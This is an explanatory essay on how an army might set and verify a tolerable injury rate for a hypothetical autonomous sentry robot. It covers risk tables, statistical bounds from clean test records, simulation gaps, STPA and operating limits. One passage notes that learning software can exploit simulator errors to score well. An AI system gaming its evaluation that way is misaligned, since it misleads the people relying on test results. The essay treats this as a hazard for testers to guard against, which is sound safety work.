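Requiring a robot to be at least as safe as a person is too strict for a trial that adds a machine to a safe place. The same standard can be much too loose in combat at night, where tired soldiers make terrible mistakes and a dangerous robot might still do better. A good average can also hide increased risk to some people. If the robot saw standing workers perfectly but often missed anyone crouching behind a crate, total injuries might fall while workers who stack the bottom shelf became less safe.

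### Reliable at what, and for whom

Wood's main point is that a weapon has no single reliability score, so its reliability should be judged for a given task and a given user. A rifle that never jams in a laboratory may jam in a swamp and jam constantly in a sandy desert, though less often if the marine using it keeps clearing out the sand.

Any limit the army sets for the sentry will therefore apply only to this route, this speed, and these guards and mechanics. If the route changes or an untrained guard replaces a trained one, the army would need to reassess whether the sentry is safe enough.

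Wood also describes machines that work as designed and still do harm. An anti-radiation missile homes in on the strongest radio source in front of it, and usually can't tell a military radar from a civilian transmitter. If it hits the civilian one, Wood blames the people who fired it there. That is fair when they knew about the limitation, but manufacturers could use the same reasoning to excuse almost any accident as misuse. A depot trial should therefore assume ordinary guards who are sometimes bored, and count every injury, whoever was at fault.

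The missile also shows that a weapon can be reliable without being safe, or the reverse. The sentry might miss half of all intruders without ever hurting anyone, or it might catch every intruder but run over a mechanic while doing so. For the first patrols, the standard for "reasonably safe" should limit injuries, and the robot's skill as a guard should be judged later.

### Reading the risk off a table

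Like the Army's manual, the Department of Defense's standard has a table that combines a grade for severity and a grade for probability into a risk level. The standard's levels are low, medium, serious and high. Again, a hazard that could kill someone never rates below medium unless someone eliminates it.

An appendix to the standard gives example figures for the probability grades. "Improbable" means less than 1 in a million, "remote" less than 1 in 1,000, and "occasional" less than 1 in 100. A weakness of the method is that these figures have no fixed unit. The appendix lets engineers count by missile firings, flight hours, years of service or the whole life of a machine.

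Suppose the sentry has a 2 in 10 million chance of killing someone on each patrol. Counted per patrol, a death is improbable, and the risk is medium. At 500 patrols a year, the chance is 1 in 10,000 a year, which is remote, and the risk is serious. Over a 20-year life, it is 1 in 500, which is occasional, and the risk is high. The rating changes with the period chosen, even though the robot is equally dangerous in all three cases. The standard requires programmes to record the numerical definitions they use, so a careful reader could notice this, but a busy officer looking at a coloured table might not.

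The table also doesn't rule out any level of risk. "Acceptable risk" means risk that the appropriate authority is willing to accept without further precautions. Even a high risk can be accepted with a formal decision and the agreement of a user representative. The table is useful for ranking hazards and making someone formally responsible for accepting them, but it has no criteria for when that person should refuse.

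The standard handles software more cautiously. Because engineers can rarely work out how often software will fail, the standard classifies it by how much control it has and how bad the result could be. The sentry's independent stop would move its software from the "autonomous" category to "semi-autonomous". As long as someone could die, though, both categories require the most thorough checking, including analysis of the code. If the army relied on the bumper and skipped that analysis, it would have to record the software's contribution as a high risk.

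The standard is still in use. *Department of Defense Joint System Safety Standards Working Group Status* (Hales, 2023) describes a 2023 change that added civilian harm to the standard's concerns. The U.S. Air Force's *DAFI91-202_AFMCSUP_AEDCSUP* (2026), a set of local rules for one of its test complexes, treats the standard's "serious" software risks as "high".

Blanchard, Novelli and colleagues, in *A Risk-Based Regulatory Approach to Autonomous Weapon Systems*, add two things to a plain risk matrix. First, as climate scientists do, they start from the hazard, who is exposed to it (including logistics and maintenance staff), how vulnerable those people are, and what could reduce the harm. Second, after using severity and likelihood to give a preliminary rating, they raise the risk rating if the knowledge behind it is weak.

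Blanchard and colleagues' illustrative table has a very coarse scale. Its lowest likelihood band runs from 0 to 0.20, so it covers both a robot that seriously hurts someone on one patrol in six and one that does so twice in 10 million patrols. With "serious" harm, both would rate as negligible. If the evidence is weak, however, the likelihood moves up a band, and the rating jumps from negligible to high. An unfinished weapon's rating depends almost entirely on this adjustment. They acknowledge the criticisms of risk matrices and suggest continuous scales as one alternative, which would suit the sentry much better.

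The other addition is risk appetite, or how much risk a community will accept for what it hopes to gain. They suggest comparing two products:

(harm to a principle × importance of that principle) ÷ (need for the weapon × importance of the interest it serves)

A high result favours protecting the principle, such as the rule that soldiers may not attack civilians, while a low result favours using the weapon. The paper gives no numbers, since there is no agreement on what they should be, and proposes that a forum of soldiers, civilians and humanitarian organisations settle them. Using the formula requires people to state what they are trading. But because military need is in the denominator, a government that considers its need great enough can make nearly any risk look worthwhile. The formula therefore needs a ceiling, for the same reason that ALARP does.

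### The objection that numbers miss the point

Some critics would not accept any injury rate, because they think it is wrong for a machine to kill a person even if it always picks the right target. Simpson and Müller trace one version of this objection to Thomas Nagel, who held that whatever we intentionally do to people, even in war, must be aimed at them as persons. A machine can't take that attitude to anyone. Sparrow develops the objection in *Robots and Respect* and concedes that it is strongest if the robot itself does the killing. If the robot is only a means by which a commander kills, the wrong depends largely on convention. Sparrow still thinks this is enough to justify demanding a ban.

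Simpson and Müller reply that conventions change. Artillery gunners kill people they never see, and hardly anyone now calls this disrespectful. They expect people to get used to robots too. This reply seems hasty, because people can also get used to things that are wrong. Others doubt the objection itself. *Is There a Right to Use Military Force Below the Threshold* suggests that appeals to human dignity may be more rhetorical than substantial until someone defines the term. Leveringhaus finds that some of the main ethical arguments do not distinguish autonomous weapons from older ones.

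The army can approve the first patrols without settling this dispute. The sentry has no live weapon, so it can't target and kill anyone. If it crushes a worker to death, that is an accident, as it would be with a forklift, and the right question is what rate of injury is acceptable.

The objection still applies indirectly at the depot, because the robot picks out real people and fires its training laser at them. A worker who thinks the finished weapon would be an abomination may not want to help perfect it by serving as a practice target, and a lower injury rate doesn't address that concern. The army could let such workers stay off the route. A good safety record on these patrols also doesn't resolve the objection if someone later proposes to load the gun.

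### Who carries the risk

The guard who walks behind the robot enlisted knowing that soldiers sometimes die, but agreed only to risks that serve some military purpose, and can't turn down tonight's patrol. *The Moral Case for the Development of Autonomous Weapon Systems* (Blog of the APA, 2022) discusses Bradley Strawser's "Principle of Unnecessary Risk", which holds, roughly, that a commander shouldn't expose soldiers to a potentially lethal risk if a safer way would achieve the same thing. Strawser used the principle to argue for replacing pilots with drones. At the depot it counts against the robot, since the guards could patrol more safely without it.

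HSE's limit of 1 in 1,000 is for workers, so it would normally apply to warehouse workers. But when they took a job around forklifts, nobody told them they would also be working near an experimental weapon. They can complain only to the employer who wants the trial.

Delivery drivers have agreed to even less, and may not know the robot exists until they meet it. HSE's stricter limit for the public is meant for people like them, but even that limit comes from a setting in which the public benefited. HSE's *Guidance on ALARP Decisions in COMAH* traces the framework to a document on nuclear power stations, which supply the public with electricity. That document followed an inquiry into a proposed station at Sizewell. The inquiry's chairman, Sir Frank Layfield, wrote that public opinion should underlie the evaluation of risk. The UK government's *Managing risks to the public* similarly advises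 officials to take explicit steps to involve the public.

Under MIL-STD-882E, the command responsible for the people at risk represents them. This is better than letting the robot's developers decide alone. But the depot's commander may badly want the robot to succeed, and consulting the commander is a poor substitute for asking the workers and delivery firms.

The limit on risk can be looser for volunteers only if a fence keeps everyone else out, because a malfunctioning robot may hit whoever is nearest. Without a fence, the limit has to suit the person in the yard who agreed to the least risk.

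### Depot or test range

Even a tiny risk is hard to justify if taking it achieves nothing. Since the human guards stay on duty, the robot's early patrols add little security, and their main benefit is what the army learns from them. The army should therefore be able to name something it will learn at the depot that it couldn't learn on a test range.

Most dangerous situations are better tested on a range than in deployment. Engineers can push a dummy in front of the robot a thousand times, in rain and in darkness, and nobody gets hurt if it fails to stop. Waiting for a real worker to step out would take longer and put that worker at risk.

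A range is less good at reproducing everyday working conditions. Test staff know they are in a test, so they don't leave a pallet on the path when their shift ends, or stop watching the robot in its third month because nothing has happened. If the army wants to know whether guards come to rely on the robot too much, or whether drivers learn to ignore its warning light, the depot may be the only place to find out. But an officer who only wants more hours of driving should get them on the range. Moving the trial there would be a practicable way to reduce the risk, so ALARP would normally require it.

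### A limit for the sentry robot

For the sentry, a fixed ceiling on risk with ALARP beneath it seems the best choice. The ceiling protects the individual worker, and ALARP requires the army to keep reducing risk below the ceiling where reasonably practicable. Wood's point about context determines what the ceiling applies to, and a matrix can help rank the hazards.

The army sets its ceiling at a 1 in 10,000 risk of death per year. It uses HSE's limit for the public rather than the one for workers because the depot's workers didn't volunteer for the trial, gain almost nothing from it, and already face other dangers at the depot.

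HSE's figure is also a limit on deaths, while the army applies it to all serious injuries, including fatal ones. Nobody yet knows what share of the people this robot seriously injures would die, and a non-fatal injury such as losing a foot is still severe. If one in ten serious injuries were fatal, the chance of death would be 1 in 100,000 a year.

HSE judges individual risk by the hypothetical person at greatest risk. So the army imagines a worker who is within the robot's reach on all 500 patrols and suffers any injury it causes. Dividing 1 in 10,000 by 500 gives 1 in 5 million, or 2 serious injuries per 10 million patrols. This is the sentry's tolerable rate, the highest frequency of serious injury the deciding authority will accept.

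| Yearly limit for one person | HSE's use of the figure (for deaths) | Equivalent at 500 patrols a year |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | Upper limit for workers | 2 per million patrols |
| 1 in 10,000 | Upper limit for the public | 2 per 10 million patrols |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | Broadly acceptable | 2 per billion patrols |

In reality, several workers share the exposure. If ten shared it equally, each would have a risk of 1 in 100,000 a year. The army shouldn't then let the robot injure ten times as many people. Assuming that one worker has all the exposure limits the total risk as well as each person's.

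The figure of 1 in 10,000 is a judgement, and a more cautious army could defend 1 in 100,000. Choosing the figure after seeing the test results would be much harder to defend. *Burden of Proof in the Autonomous Weapons Debate*, though sympathetic to such weapons, warns that if the weapons fail their tests, industry and interested militaries may press for lower requirements. Before testing starts, the army should write down the rate, whether it is per patrol, per hour or per year, and what counts as a serious injury.

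At the tolerable rate, the depot would see one serious injury in 10,000 years on average, so nobody can check whether the sentry robot meets its limit by sending it out and waiting. An early injury would still be informative. If the robot met its limit, the chance of it seriously hurting someone in its first year would be at most 1 in 10,000. If it did hurt someone that year, it would be far more reasonable to conclude that it doesn't meet the limit than to blame bad luck. With the malaria drug, a single hallucinating patient proves very little, because the company expects a few.

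## What tests can show before the first mission

Waiting for an injury at the depot would take thousands of years, so the army has to collect its evidence beforehand, where nobody can get hurt. Engineers could mark out a copy of the depot route on a test range, add pallets and parked trucks, put dummies where workers would walk, and send the sentry robot around it repeatedly.

Tests on an empty range produce no injuries, so the engineers count hazardous faults. A hazardous fault is a failure that would injure someone if nothing stopped it and a person were in the way. Examples include driving into a dummy, heading for a dummy until the bumper triggers a stop, and swerving across bare concrete where a worker could have been standing. Usually nobody would be in the way, so hazardous faults should be much more common than injuries, and a much shorter test can reveal them. A clean patrol is one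 without a hazardous fault.

### What a clean record proves

If the chance of a hazardous fault on any one patrol is p, the chance of a clean patrol is 1 − p. If one patrol has no effect on the next, the chance of two clean patrols in a row is (1 − p) × (1 − p), and the chance of n in a row is (1 − p)^n.

Suppose the robot completes 300 patrols without a failure. A robot that failed on 1 patrol in 10 would have practically no chance of doing that. One that failed on 1 in 100 would do so about 5% of the time, and one that failed on 1 in 1,000 about 74% of the time. The record therefore rules out a failure rate of 1 in 10, makes 1 in 100 look unlikely, and is only weak evidence against 1 in 1,000.

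Statisticians often draw the line at 5%. The 95% upper bound is a failure rate so high that, were it the true one, a test record this good would occur at most 5% of the time. To find it, set

(1 − p)^n = 0.05

and take logarithms, which gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, or about −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is very close to −p, so

p ≈ 3/n

For 300 clean patrols, the bound is 3/300, or 1 in 100.

| Clean patrols | 95% upper bound | Time needed at 500 patrols a year |
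|---|---|---|
| 30 | 1 in 10 | 3 weeks |
| 300 | 1 in 100 | 7 months |
| 3,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 6 years |
| 15 million | 2 in 10 million | 30,000 years |

A robot that never fails will always complete 300 clean patrols, but one that fails once in 150 patrols on average will also do so about one time in seven, so the bound is not an estimate of how often the robot fails. Nor does it mean there is a 95% chance that the true rate is below 1 in 100, because that chance also depends on how safe such robots usually are. If nearly every prototype from this workshop has been dangerous, a clean record is more likely to be luck.

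The last row of the table is the sentry's tolerable rate, 2 serious injuries per 10 million patrols. To prove from its patrol record alone that the robot meets this rate, the army would need about 15 million patrols without a serious injury. Even a hundred copies of the robot, each making 20 patrols a day on the range, would take about 20 years. Carmakers have the same problem. Lambertenghi, Weissl and colleagues (2026), in *The Reality Gap in Automated Driving Systems Testing*, note that it would take hundreds of millions of kilometres to show with statistical confidence that a self-driving car's fatality rate is comparable to a human driver's.

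A bound of 1 in 100 is 50,000 times the tolerable rate, but the bound is for faults and the tolerable rate is for injuries. Devices that limit the effects of a fault may make up much of the difference. The trial patrols only need to provide a credible figure for the fault rate.

### When a patrol goes wrong

Suppose the robot hits a dummy on patrol 212 and finishes the other 299 patrols cleanly. The engineers now need the failure rate at which a record with *at most one* fault would occur 5% of the time. They solve

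(1 − p)^n + n × p × (1 − p)^(n−1) = 0.05

which gives about 4.7/n. (For two faults it is about 6.3/n, and for three about 7.8/n.) The bound for 300 patrols rises from 1 in 100 to about 1 in 64. To get back to 1 in 100, the robot would have to reach about 470 patrols with no further fault.

The engineers will probably prefer to find the cause, repair it and remove the fault from the record. But they can remove it only if they treat the repaired robot as a new one, which means also discarding the 211 clean patrols that came before the fault and restarting the count at zero.

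Engineers often learn more from one fault than from a hundred patrols without one, because they can study the log, repeat the situation and check whether the repair works. If it does, they have good reason to believe that this fault is gone, but they still don't know how many others they haven't found.

### Assumptions behind the number

The formula is reliable only to the extent that the trials resemble the mission. Suppose that 270 of the 300 patrols were in dry weather and 30 in rain. Thirty clean patrols support a bound of only about 1 in 10, so the robot could be failing on nearly a tenth of its wet patrols. If half the patrols at the depot this winter are wet, the overall failure rate could be as high as 1 in 20, even though all 300 trial patrols were clean.

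Weather, terrain, bystanders and enemy actions can combine in billions or even trillions of ways, according to the Department of Defense's 2025 guidebook, so no one can test every combination. The guidebook also notes that testers who repeat one set of conditions learn something about how much the system's behavior varies, but very little about how it behaves under different ones.

The patrols also have to be independent. If ten copies of the sentry drive round the range together for 30 nights, they make 300 patrols. But if fog is the most likely cause of a fault and all ten robots run the same software, they might all fail on a foggy night, while none would fail on a clear one. The army has then in effect tested only 30 nights, and the bound is 1 in 10 instead of 1 in 100. The 300 patrols provide more evidence about mechanical faults, because each robot wears out its own brakes.

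Another assumption is that nobody chose when to start or stop counting based on how the results looked. A robot that fails on 1 patrol in 100 has only a 5% chance of completing its first 300 patrols without a failure. But if the team restarts the count after every failure, the robot will eventually complete 300 in a row, after about 1,900 patrols on average, or less than four years at 500 a year. A report that mentioned only the last 300 patrols would describe them accurately, but by leaving out the earlier failures it would make the robot seem much more reliable than it is.

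A team that stops its first run after 200 clean patrols because it is nervous about the next 100 can still use the formula, but gets a weaker bound of about 1 in 67. The result is misleading if the team discards an earlier run, or keeps extending a test that has had faults until the ratio looks acceptable. Writing down the number of patrols in advance and publishing all the runs prevents both.

### Updates and learning

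Test results apply to one version of the software. If developers release an update every week, as the Defense Science Board expects some to do, a robot that makes 500 patrols a year completes about ten on each version. Ten patrols without a failure show, with 95% confidence, only that the failure rate is below about 1 in 4 patrols.

A small software change can create a risk that earlier tests did not measure. Suppose guards complain that the sentry stops for blowing leaves and then waits too long before moving on. An engineer shortens how long the software keeps an object in memory after it leaves view, from ten seconds to two. This one-line change stops the complaints. But the sentry will now lose track of a worker who crouches out of view for three seconds, and the earlier patrols can't show how often that will happen.

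Engineers can rerun their old tests after each change, a practice called regression testing. This takes little effort in simulation and catches old faults that have come back. It is less useful for catching new faults, which may not appear in any of the old tests.

Testers could also keep some of the evidence by separating the software into parts, which the Department of Defense calls code isolation. If the software that controls the brakes runs apart from the software that writes the patrol report, a change to the report software would not require extensive new testing of the brakes. However, the guidebook's discussion of modular design warns that components can have hidden links. For example, if both programs share a processor, a new feature that compresses video for the report could delay a braking command.

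The team could also give old evidence partial credit. The guidebook recommends Bayesian statistics, which combine prior knowledge with new data. In a very simple version, the team might agree that each old patrol is worth a tenth of a new one. The 300 old patrols would count as 30, and ten clean patrols on the new version would bring the total to 40, for a bound of about 1 in 13. But the test data don't show whether a tenth is the right weight, and a team in a hurry could choose a half. The team should therefore choose the weight before the new version runs, and should choose zero if the update affects how the robot brakes or detects people.

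If the robot keeps learning during its patrols, there is no final version to test. The guidebook describes "catastrophic forgetting", in which new lessons eventually replace nearly everything the system learned in its original training. The danger is greatest for important but rare situations. A sentry that meets an empty path on almost every patrol could slowly lose its ability to recognise a person lying on the ground. Its run of clean patrols would still get longer, so the formula would give a better bound even as the robot got worse. The army should therefore freeze the software for the first patrols.

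### Simulated patrols

A computer could run 15 million patrols much faster than any fleet of robots. If none of them had a fault, they would support an upper bound on the fault rate of 2 in 10 million patrols, but only for a simulated robot in a simulated yard. If reflections from wet paint caused a fault once in 2,000 patrols on the real route, and the simulation left those reflections out, running more simulated patrols would not reveal the fault.

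Engineers call the difference between simulated and real behaviour the reality gap. Lambertenghi, Weissl and colleagues describe two ways it can spoil a test. A simulation that is harder than the real world creates false alarms, so engineers waste time and money on faults the real machine doesn't have. One that is easier creates false confidence, which is more serious because it could put a dangerous robot into service.

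*From Abstraction to Reality* (2025), which sets out how DARPA would like to narrow the gap, divides its sources into perception, planning and control. Simulated cameras may miss effects of light and weather, simulated events tend to be more predictable than real ones, and real tyres slip in ways the model doesn't include. *The Reality Gap in Robotics* (2025) adds a worse problem. Software that learns in a simulator can get excellent scores by exploiting the simulator's errors. If the simulated tyres grip too well, the sentry may learn to brake late.

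Computing delays are easy to overlook. *Bridging the Sim-to-Real Gap under Real-Time Constraints in Autonomous Racing* (2026) treats them as a separate source of error, alongside physics and sensing. If an image from the sentry's real camera reaches the software 0.3 seconds late, the robot travels another 45 centimetres at walking pace before it can react. Speeding up the simulation can hide such delays. The Department of Defense warns that some autonomy software works properly only in real time, so running it faster may make the results less realistic.

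The guidebook says that testers should use simulation to complement live testing, not replace it. It recommends mixing "live, virtual and constructive" tests. In a constructive test of the sentry, both the robot and the guards would exist only in the computer. In a virtual test, a real guard would supervise a simulated robot from a screen, and in a live test the real robot would drive round the range. Testers start with mostly constructive tests and add more of the others as the system matures. Simulated tests find many faults cheaply, but a guard at a screen knows that nobody can get hurt, and may press the stop button earlier or later than a guard in the yard would.

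Military test programmes can still be quite small. *A Systematic Digital Engineering Approach to Verification & Validation* (2025), written with a US Army vehicle centre, tested an autonomous light tactical vehicle on a simulated dirt road. The team automatically generated 128 cases by combining times of day, weather and software versions. This is a sensible way to find which combinations cause trouble. But the cases were not random draws from the vehicle's future missions, so putting 128 into the formula would not give a valid bound of 1 in 43.

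### How well simulation predicts the field

The closest comparison with the sentry is Majhor and Bos's (2025) study of a wheeled off-road robot, *Performance Characterization of a Point-Cloud-Based Path Planner in Off-Road Terrain*. The robot's task was to drive from one point to another over rough ground. Majhor and Bos ran 30,000 simulated trials with 20 combinations of settings for the route-planning software, then tested a good, a typical and a poor combination in 30 field trials.

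The robot reached its goal in about 98% of the simulated trials and in all of the real ones. The three combinations also kept their relative performance in the real trials, and changing the settings had such similar effects in both kinds of trial that Majhor and Bos think small field tests could replace large ones.

This is encouraging, but the clean-record formula shows that 30 trials are too few to pin down the failure rate. If the real robot failed at the simulated rate of 2%, it would still have a 55% chance of completing 30 trials without a failure. Thirty clean trials are also compatible with a failure rate of almost 10%, five times the simulated one. So the study is good evidence that simulation can help engineers choose between settings, but weak evidence that it predicts how often the robot fails. The trials were also fairly easy for the robot. It had a map of the area in advance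 and could locate itself to within centimetres, since Majhor and Bos wanted to keep positioning errors out of the comparison.

Even the ranking of settings doesn't always carry over from simulation to reality. *Bridging the Sim-to-Real Gap under Real-Time Constraints in Autonomous Racing* proposes that teams check for a "performance flip", where the design that wins in simulation loses in reality. An army that has used simulation to choose between two braking programs should therefore test both on the range.

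Lambertenghi, Flores Valdez and Stocco (2025), in *A Multi-Modality Evaluation of the Reality Gap in Autonomous Driving Systems*, looked at where the differences come from. They used a small model car with a camera and a depth sensor, and drove it round indoor tracks with obstacles. They repeated the same scenarios in four ways:

- entirely in simulation;
- with the real car moving but its sensors receiving simulated pictures;
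- in "mixed reality", with the real car and real pictures into which a computer had inserted virtual obstacles;
- entirely in the real world.

Pure simulation understated how much the car's behaviour varied, while mixed-reality tests came closest to the real world. Differences in what the car saw changed its behaviour more than differences in how it moved. Some failures appeared in one kind of test but not in another.

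The finding about variation matters for safety because a simulation can get the average right and still hide a danger. Suppose the sentry stops in 0.8 metres on average, both in simulation and on the range, and a worker is standing 1.5 metres away. If the simulated stopping distances have a standard deviation of 5 centimetres, the sentry will practically never reach the worker in simulation. If the real distances follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 30 centimetres, it will reach the worker about once in 100 stops. The Department of Defense therefore wants testers to compare the variability of simulated and live results as well as their averages.

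A model car in a laboratory is too different from a 500 kg robot in a yard for the army to rely on the study's numbers, but the army could use its mixed-reality method. The sentry could drive along the real depot fence on a Sunday, with nobody there, while a computer inserted virtual workers into its camera picture. This would test the real brakes, concrete and evening light, although the workers would still do only what a programmer had scripted.

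Comparisons between simulation and the real world have to use the same software in both. In *Autonomous Trail Racing with a Bicycle Robot* (2026), one version of the robot's software averaged 9.8 metres per second in simulation, while the robot managed only 3.0 to 3.8 on real trails. These speeds can't be used to measure the gap between simulation and reality, because the real robot was running different software, which its makers had tuned for robustness over speed. They measured the gap only where the same software had run on the same track in both.

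Research on the gap between simulation and reality has concentrated on narrowing it. Lambertenghi and colleagues reviewed 235 studies of automated driving and found that 103 only tried to reduce the gap, 56 only measured it and 76 did both. They caution that a more realistic simulator does not by itself show that simulated and physical tests would lead to the same verdict. The army needs to know whether a sentry patrol that is clean in simulation would also be clean on the range, and it can find out only by running some of the same patrols in both.

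### The lesson from self-driving cars

Mary Cummings, a former US Navy fighter pilot who now directs a robotics centre, gives the strongest warning against relying on simulation. *What Self-driving Car Operations Can Teach Us about Incorporating AI into Weapons* (Cummings, 2026) uses the reports that American companies must file when a car crashes with its automation switched on, and sorts California's 2023 self-driving crashes into four groups.

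| What went wrong | Share of crashes | Did designers anticipate it? |
|---|---|---|
| Car possibly detected something that wasn't there | 50% | No |
| Car mishandled unexpected actions by others | 33% | No |
| Car missed something that was there | 10% | Yes |
| Car planned badly | 7% | Yes |

Most of the crashes were therefore of types that, according to Cummings, emerged only once the cars were on real roads. Cummings concludes that developers who test only in simulation may never discover some of the weapons' failures, and wants governments to pay for physical test ranges.

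In the largest group of crashes, the self-driving car braked hard and another car hit it from behind. Attributing these crashes to false detections is partly an inference, since some of the cars may have had a good reason to brake. Cummings notes that about 30% of crashes with human drivers are of this kind, and that nobody knows what causes the false detections. The percentages are shares of crashes, so they don't show how often the cars crashed.

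Simulation may be able to reproduce these failures, but only after engineers know what to include. Once they know that a low sun may make a car brake for no reason, they can simulate a low sun. Cummings's conclusion and Majhor and Bos's more optimistic one can therefore both be right. Majhor and Bos used simulation to measure the effects of settings they already knew about, while the companies in California ran into problems they had not thought of.

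A test range has a milder version of the same weakness, because test staff tend to move the dummies sensibly. The army could ask warehouse workers to operate the dummies by remote control and make them do whatever the workers would normally do at the end of a long shift.

Some of the sentry's trials should continue after the robot hits a dummy, to show what it does next. A range could easily leave this test out. In San Francisco in 2023, a car with a human driver knocked a pedestrian into the path of a self-driving car operated by Cruise. The Cruise car braked hard but hit her, then failed to detect that she was underneath it and drove to the kerb, dragging her about 20 feet. An engineer who ends each trial as soon as the robot touches a dummy would never see a failure like this.

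### Looking for faults on purpose

Engineers can find rare faults more efficiently by working out in advance where the sentry robot is likely to be dangerous than by running random trial patrols. One method for this is System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), which treats an accident as a failure of control that can happen even if every part works as its designer intended. The Department of Defense's guidebook divides STPA into four steps, and each can be tried on the sentry.

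The loss to avoid is a serious injury to a worker. The hazard is the robot moving while someone is close in front of it, so the robot must stay still whenever anyone is there.

A diagram of the **control structure** shows that the software commands the motors and brakes, the cameras and wheel sensors send information back to it, and the guard walking behind can press the stop button.

**Look for unsafe control actions.** Take the command "hold the brakes". The guidebook lists four ways in which a command can become unsafe:

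- The software never gives it, and the robot drives into the worker.
- It gives the command when it shouldn't. If the robot has already trapped someone against a truck, holding the brakes keeps the person trapped.
- It gives the command too late.
- It gives the command at the right time but ends it too soon.

**Explaining how it could happen.** The sentry's brakes could release too soon after it stops correctly for a worker who steps in front of it. The worker might crouch below the camera's field of view to pick up a dropped scanner. After two seconds, the software discards the object it can no longer detect, the path appears clear, and the robot drives forward.

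The camera, brakes and software in this story all worked as their designers intended, and the injury results from the setting an engineer changed because of the leaves. The remedy might be a rule that after stopping for a person, the robot stays still until a guard releases it or it detects that the person has left. The analysis also gives testers a specific test to run, in which a dummy crouches in front of the robot many times, in several positions.

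There is some evidence that STPA finds problems other methods miss. The guidebook describes a 2023 case study by Ryan Bowers and John Thomas of an uncrewed aircraft flown by a neural network. The aircraft had already been through the required airworthiness and safety processes. Before its flight test, a team applied STPA and found 50 more safety-critical issues, which is a lot for an aircraft about to fly. The findings led to 49 changes in the test procedures. For example, it was sometimes unclear how control should pass between the human and the software, and a manoeuvre meant to make that handover safe might not have been safe. This is only one case, and it doesn't show how many of the 50 issues would have caused an accident.

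STPA can show that the sentry might run over a crouching worker, but not how often this would happen. The results also depend heavily on who takes part. A team of software engineers who have never worked in a warehouse might not think of the dropped scanner.

Boundary testing relies less on imagination. A program varies the conditions in a simulation and searches for those under which the robot's behaviour changes sharply. It might find that the sentry detects a worker in dark clothing at 20 metres, but only at 3 metres once the light falls below a certain level. Engineers can then test around that light level at the test range. The search is useful only if the simulation represents the camera well enough, since otherwise the real change may happen at a different light level.

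In adversarial testing, the testers play the enemy. They might smear mud on the camera, shine a torch into it, or walk past hidden behind a large box, as a thief would. The Department of Defense warns that the results depend on guesses about how adversaries behave, and that real ones may act differently. In failure path testing, engineers cause faults on purpose. They cut the radio link, send corrupted data or fill the computer's memory, and check that the robot stops safely. Complex software can usually fail in far too many ways for anyone to test them all.

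The army should keep one record for finding faults and another, made under conditions like those of the mission, for estimating how often they occur. Faults from these tests belong in the first record and should not go straight into the clean-record calculation. If the robot fails in half of the trials at the worst possible light level, it won't necessarily fail on half of its patrols, because that light may last for only five minutes a day. The opposite mistake would be to add 200 easy successes in an empty hall to the 300 trial patrols and claim a bound for 500.

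### Mathematical proof

The methods described so far all test a sample of the robot's behavior. Formal verification instead uses mathematics to prove that a design satisfies a precise rule in every case that a model of the design covers. For a rule about braking, such a proof would be more useful than any number of trial patrols.

For the sentry, engineers might prove that the software never commands a speed above zero when it registers a person within five metres. The proof would cover every possible order of events inside the program, including ones that might not occur in a million patrols, such as a brake command and a new route command arriving at the same instant.

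But the proof covers only what the software does after it detects a person. If it classifies a worker in a grey coat as a concrete post, it drives on without breaking the rule. The same applies to the crouching worker, whom it also fails to detect. To prove that the software will always recognise a person, the engineers would first need an exact mathematical description of what people look like, in any coat and any light.

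The Department of Defense accepts that formal verification may not suit the parts of a system that interact with the physical world in complicated ways. Even if engineers prove that the brakes will receive the right command, they still have to measure whether the brakes will stop 500 kg on wet concrete.

Proof works best on the small, exact parts of the sentry, such as the logic that decides which of two conflicting commands takes priority. Testers can then use the trial patrols mainly to check vision and movement, which are harder to describe exactly.

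### Projecting improvement

Suppose the sentry had 8 hazardous faults in its first 100 trial patrols, 4 in the next 100 after repairs, and 2 in the 100 after that. Each set of patrols took a month. Engineers call a line through such points a growth curve, and they extend it to predict when a system will be good enough.

The fault rate halved every month. At that pace, it would take about 17 more months to fall from 2 in 100 to the tolerable rate of 2 in 10 million. This forecast is based on only 14 faults, and it holds only if the engineers keep halving the rate long after they have repaired all the obvious problems and are looking for ones that occur once in a million patrols.

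The Department of Defense recommends growth curves but warns that testers may choose a curve that doesn't suit the data, estimate its parameters badly, or ignore its assumptions. It also warns that simple curves may not suit complex systems, and that most don't account for changes in the environment. If the sentry's first patrols took place in a wet March and the latest in a dry May, some of the improvement may be due to the weather.

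A growth curve also combines results from different versions of the robot, because repairs make the curve fall. A manager can use it to see whether the repairs are working, or whether progress has stalled and the project needs more people. It can't replace a test of the version that will go to the depot. When faults are rare enough, the engineers should stop changing the software, decide how many trial patrols to run, and count only the results from those patrols.

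## Limits on the weapon, and accidents where limits failed

Operating limits restrict where, when, how fast and with what payload a system may act. They can close much of the gap between what the sentry robot's 300 clean patrols show and the rate of injury that would be tolerable. They don't improve the robot's software, but they change what happens after it makes a mistake, which is often far easier to test.

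### What limits take out of the tests

Removing the ammunition saves the most testing. The army would need evidence that the software on a robot with a live gun almost never mistakes a worker for an intruder, in any clothing and any light. If a training laser replaces the gun, a sergeant can check by looking that the robot carries nothing that can fire a bullet.

A speed cap means there are fewer situations in which the sentry can't stop in time. At 1.5 metres per second, the sentry stops in 0.8 metres on average. Suppose it travels 0.3 metres before the brakes act and 0.5 metres while they slow it down. If the speed doubles, the distance before braking doubles and the braking distance quadruples, so at 3 metres per second the sentry would need 2.6 metres to stop.

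The speed cap is much more useful if it doesn't depend on the main software. If the same program drives the robot and limits its speed, the fault that sends the robot towards a worker may also remove the limit. Low gearing keeps the wheels from turning faster than walking pace on level ground, whatever the software commands.

Engineers can test a wire fence by rolling a 500 kg cart into it. But a geofence is a boundary that exists only as coordinates in a computer, so it depends on the robot's estimate of its own position. If that estimate is off by 30 metres, the robot can leave its depot while its software still records it as inside.

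A timer that shuts off the engine is also a limit, because it caps how long a failure can do damage. A 30-minute timer would reduce the distance the armed drone boat could run out of control from 60 nautical miles to 10.

If safety depends on keeping people away from the robot, the evidence for it has to come from how warehouse workers behave rather than from how the robot performs. A painted lane and a written rule will keep most workers off the route most of the time, but somebody will take a short cut across it when it rains. The army should therefore measure the share of each patrol during which anyone is within the robot's reach. It could do this with cameras along the fence, and suspend patrols if the share went above 2%.

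Human supervision, the limit people tend to think of first, varies greatly in strength. Scharre distinguishes semi-autonomous machines, which stop after each task and wait for approval, from supervised ones, which continue until somebody intervenes. If the guard overseeing a patrol robot daydreams, a semi-autonomous robot waits and the patrol runs late, but a supervised one keeps moving and can hit somebody. A button that the guard must keep squeezing for the robot to run is a partial remedy. The robot stops if the guard faints or wanders off, but a bored guard may squeeze the button for hours without watching.

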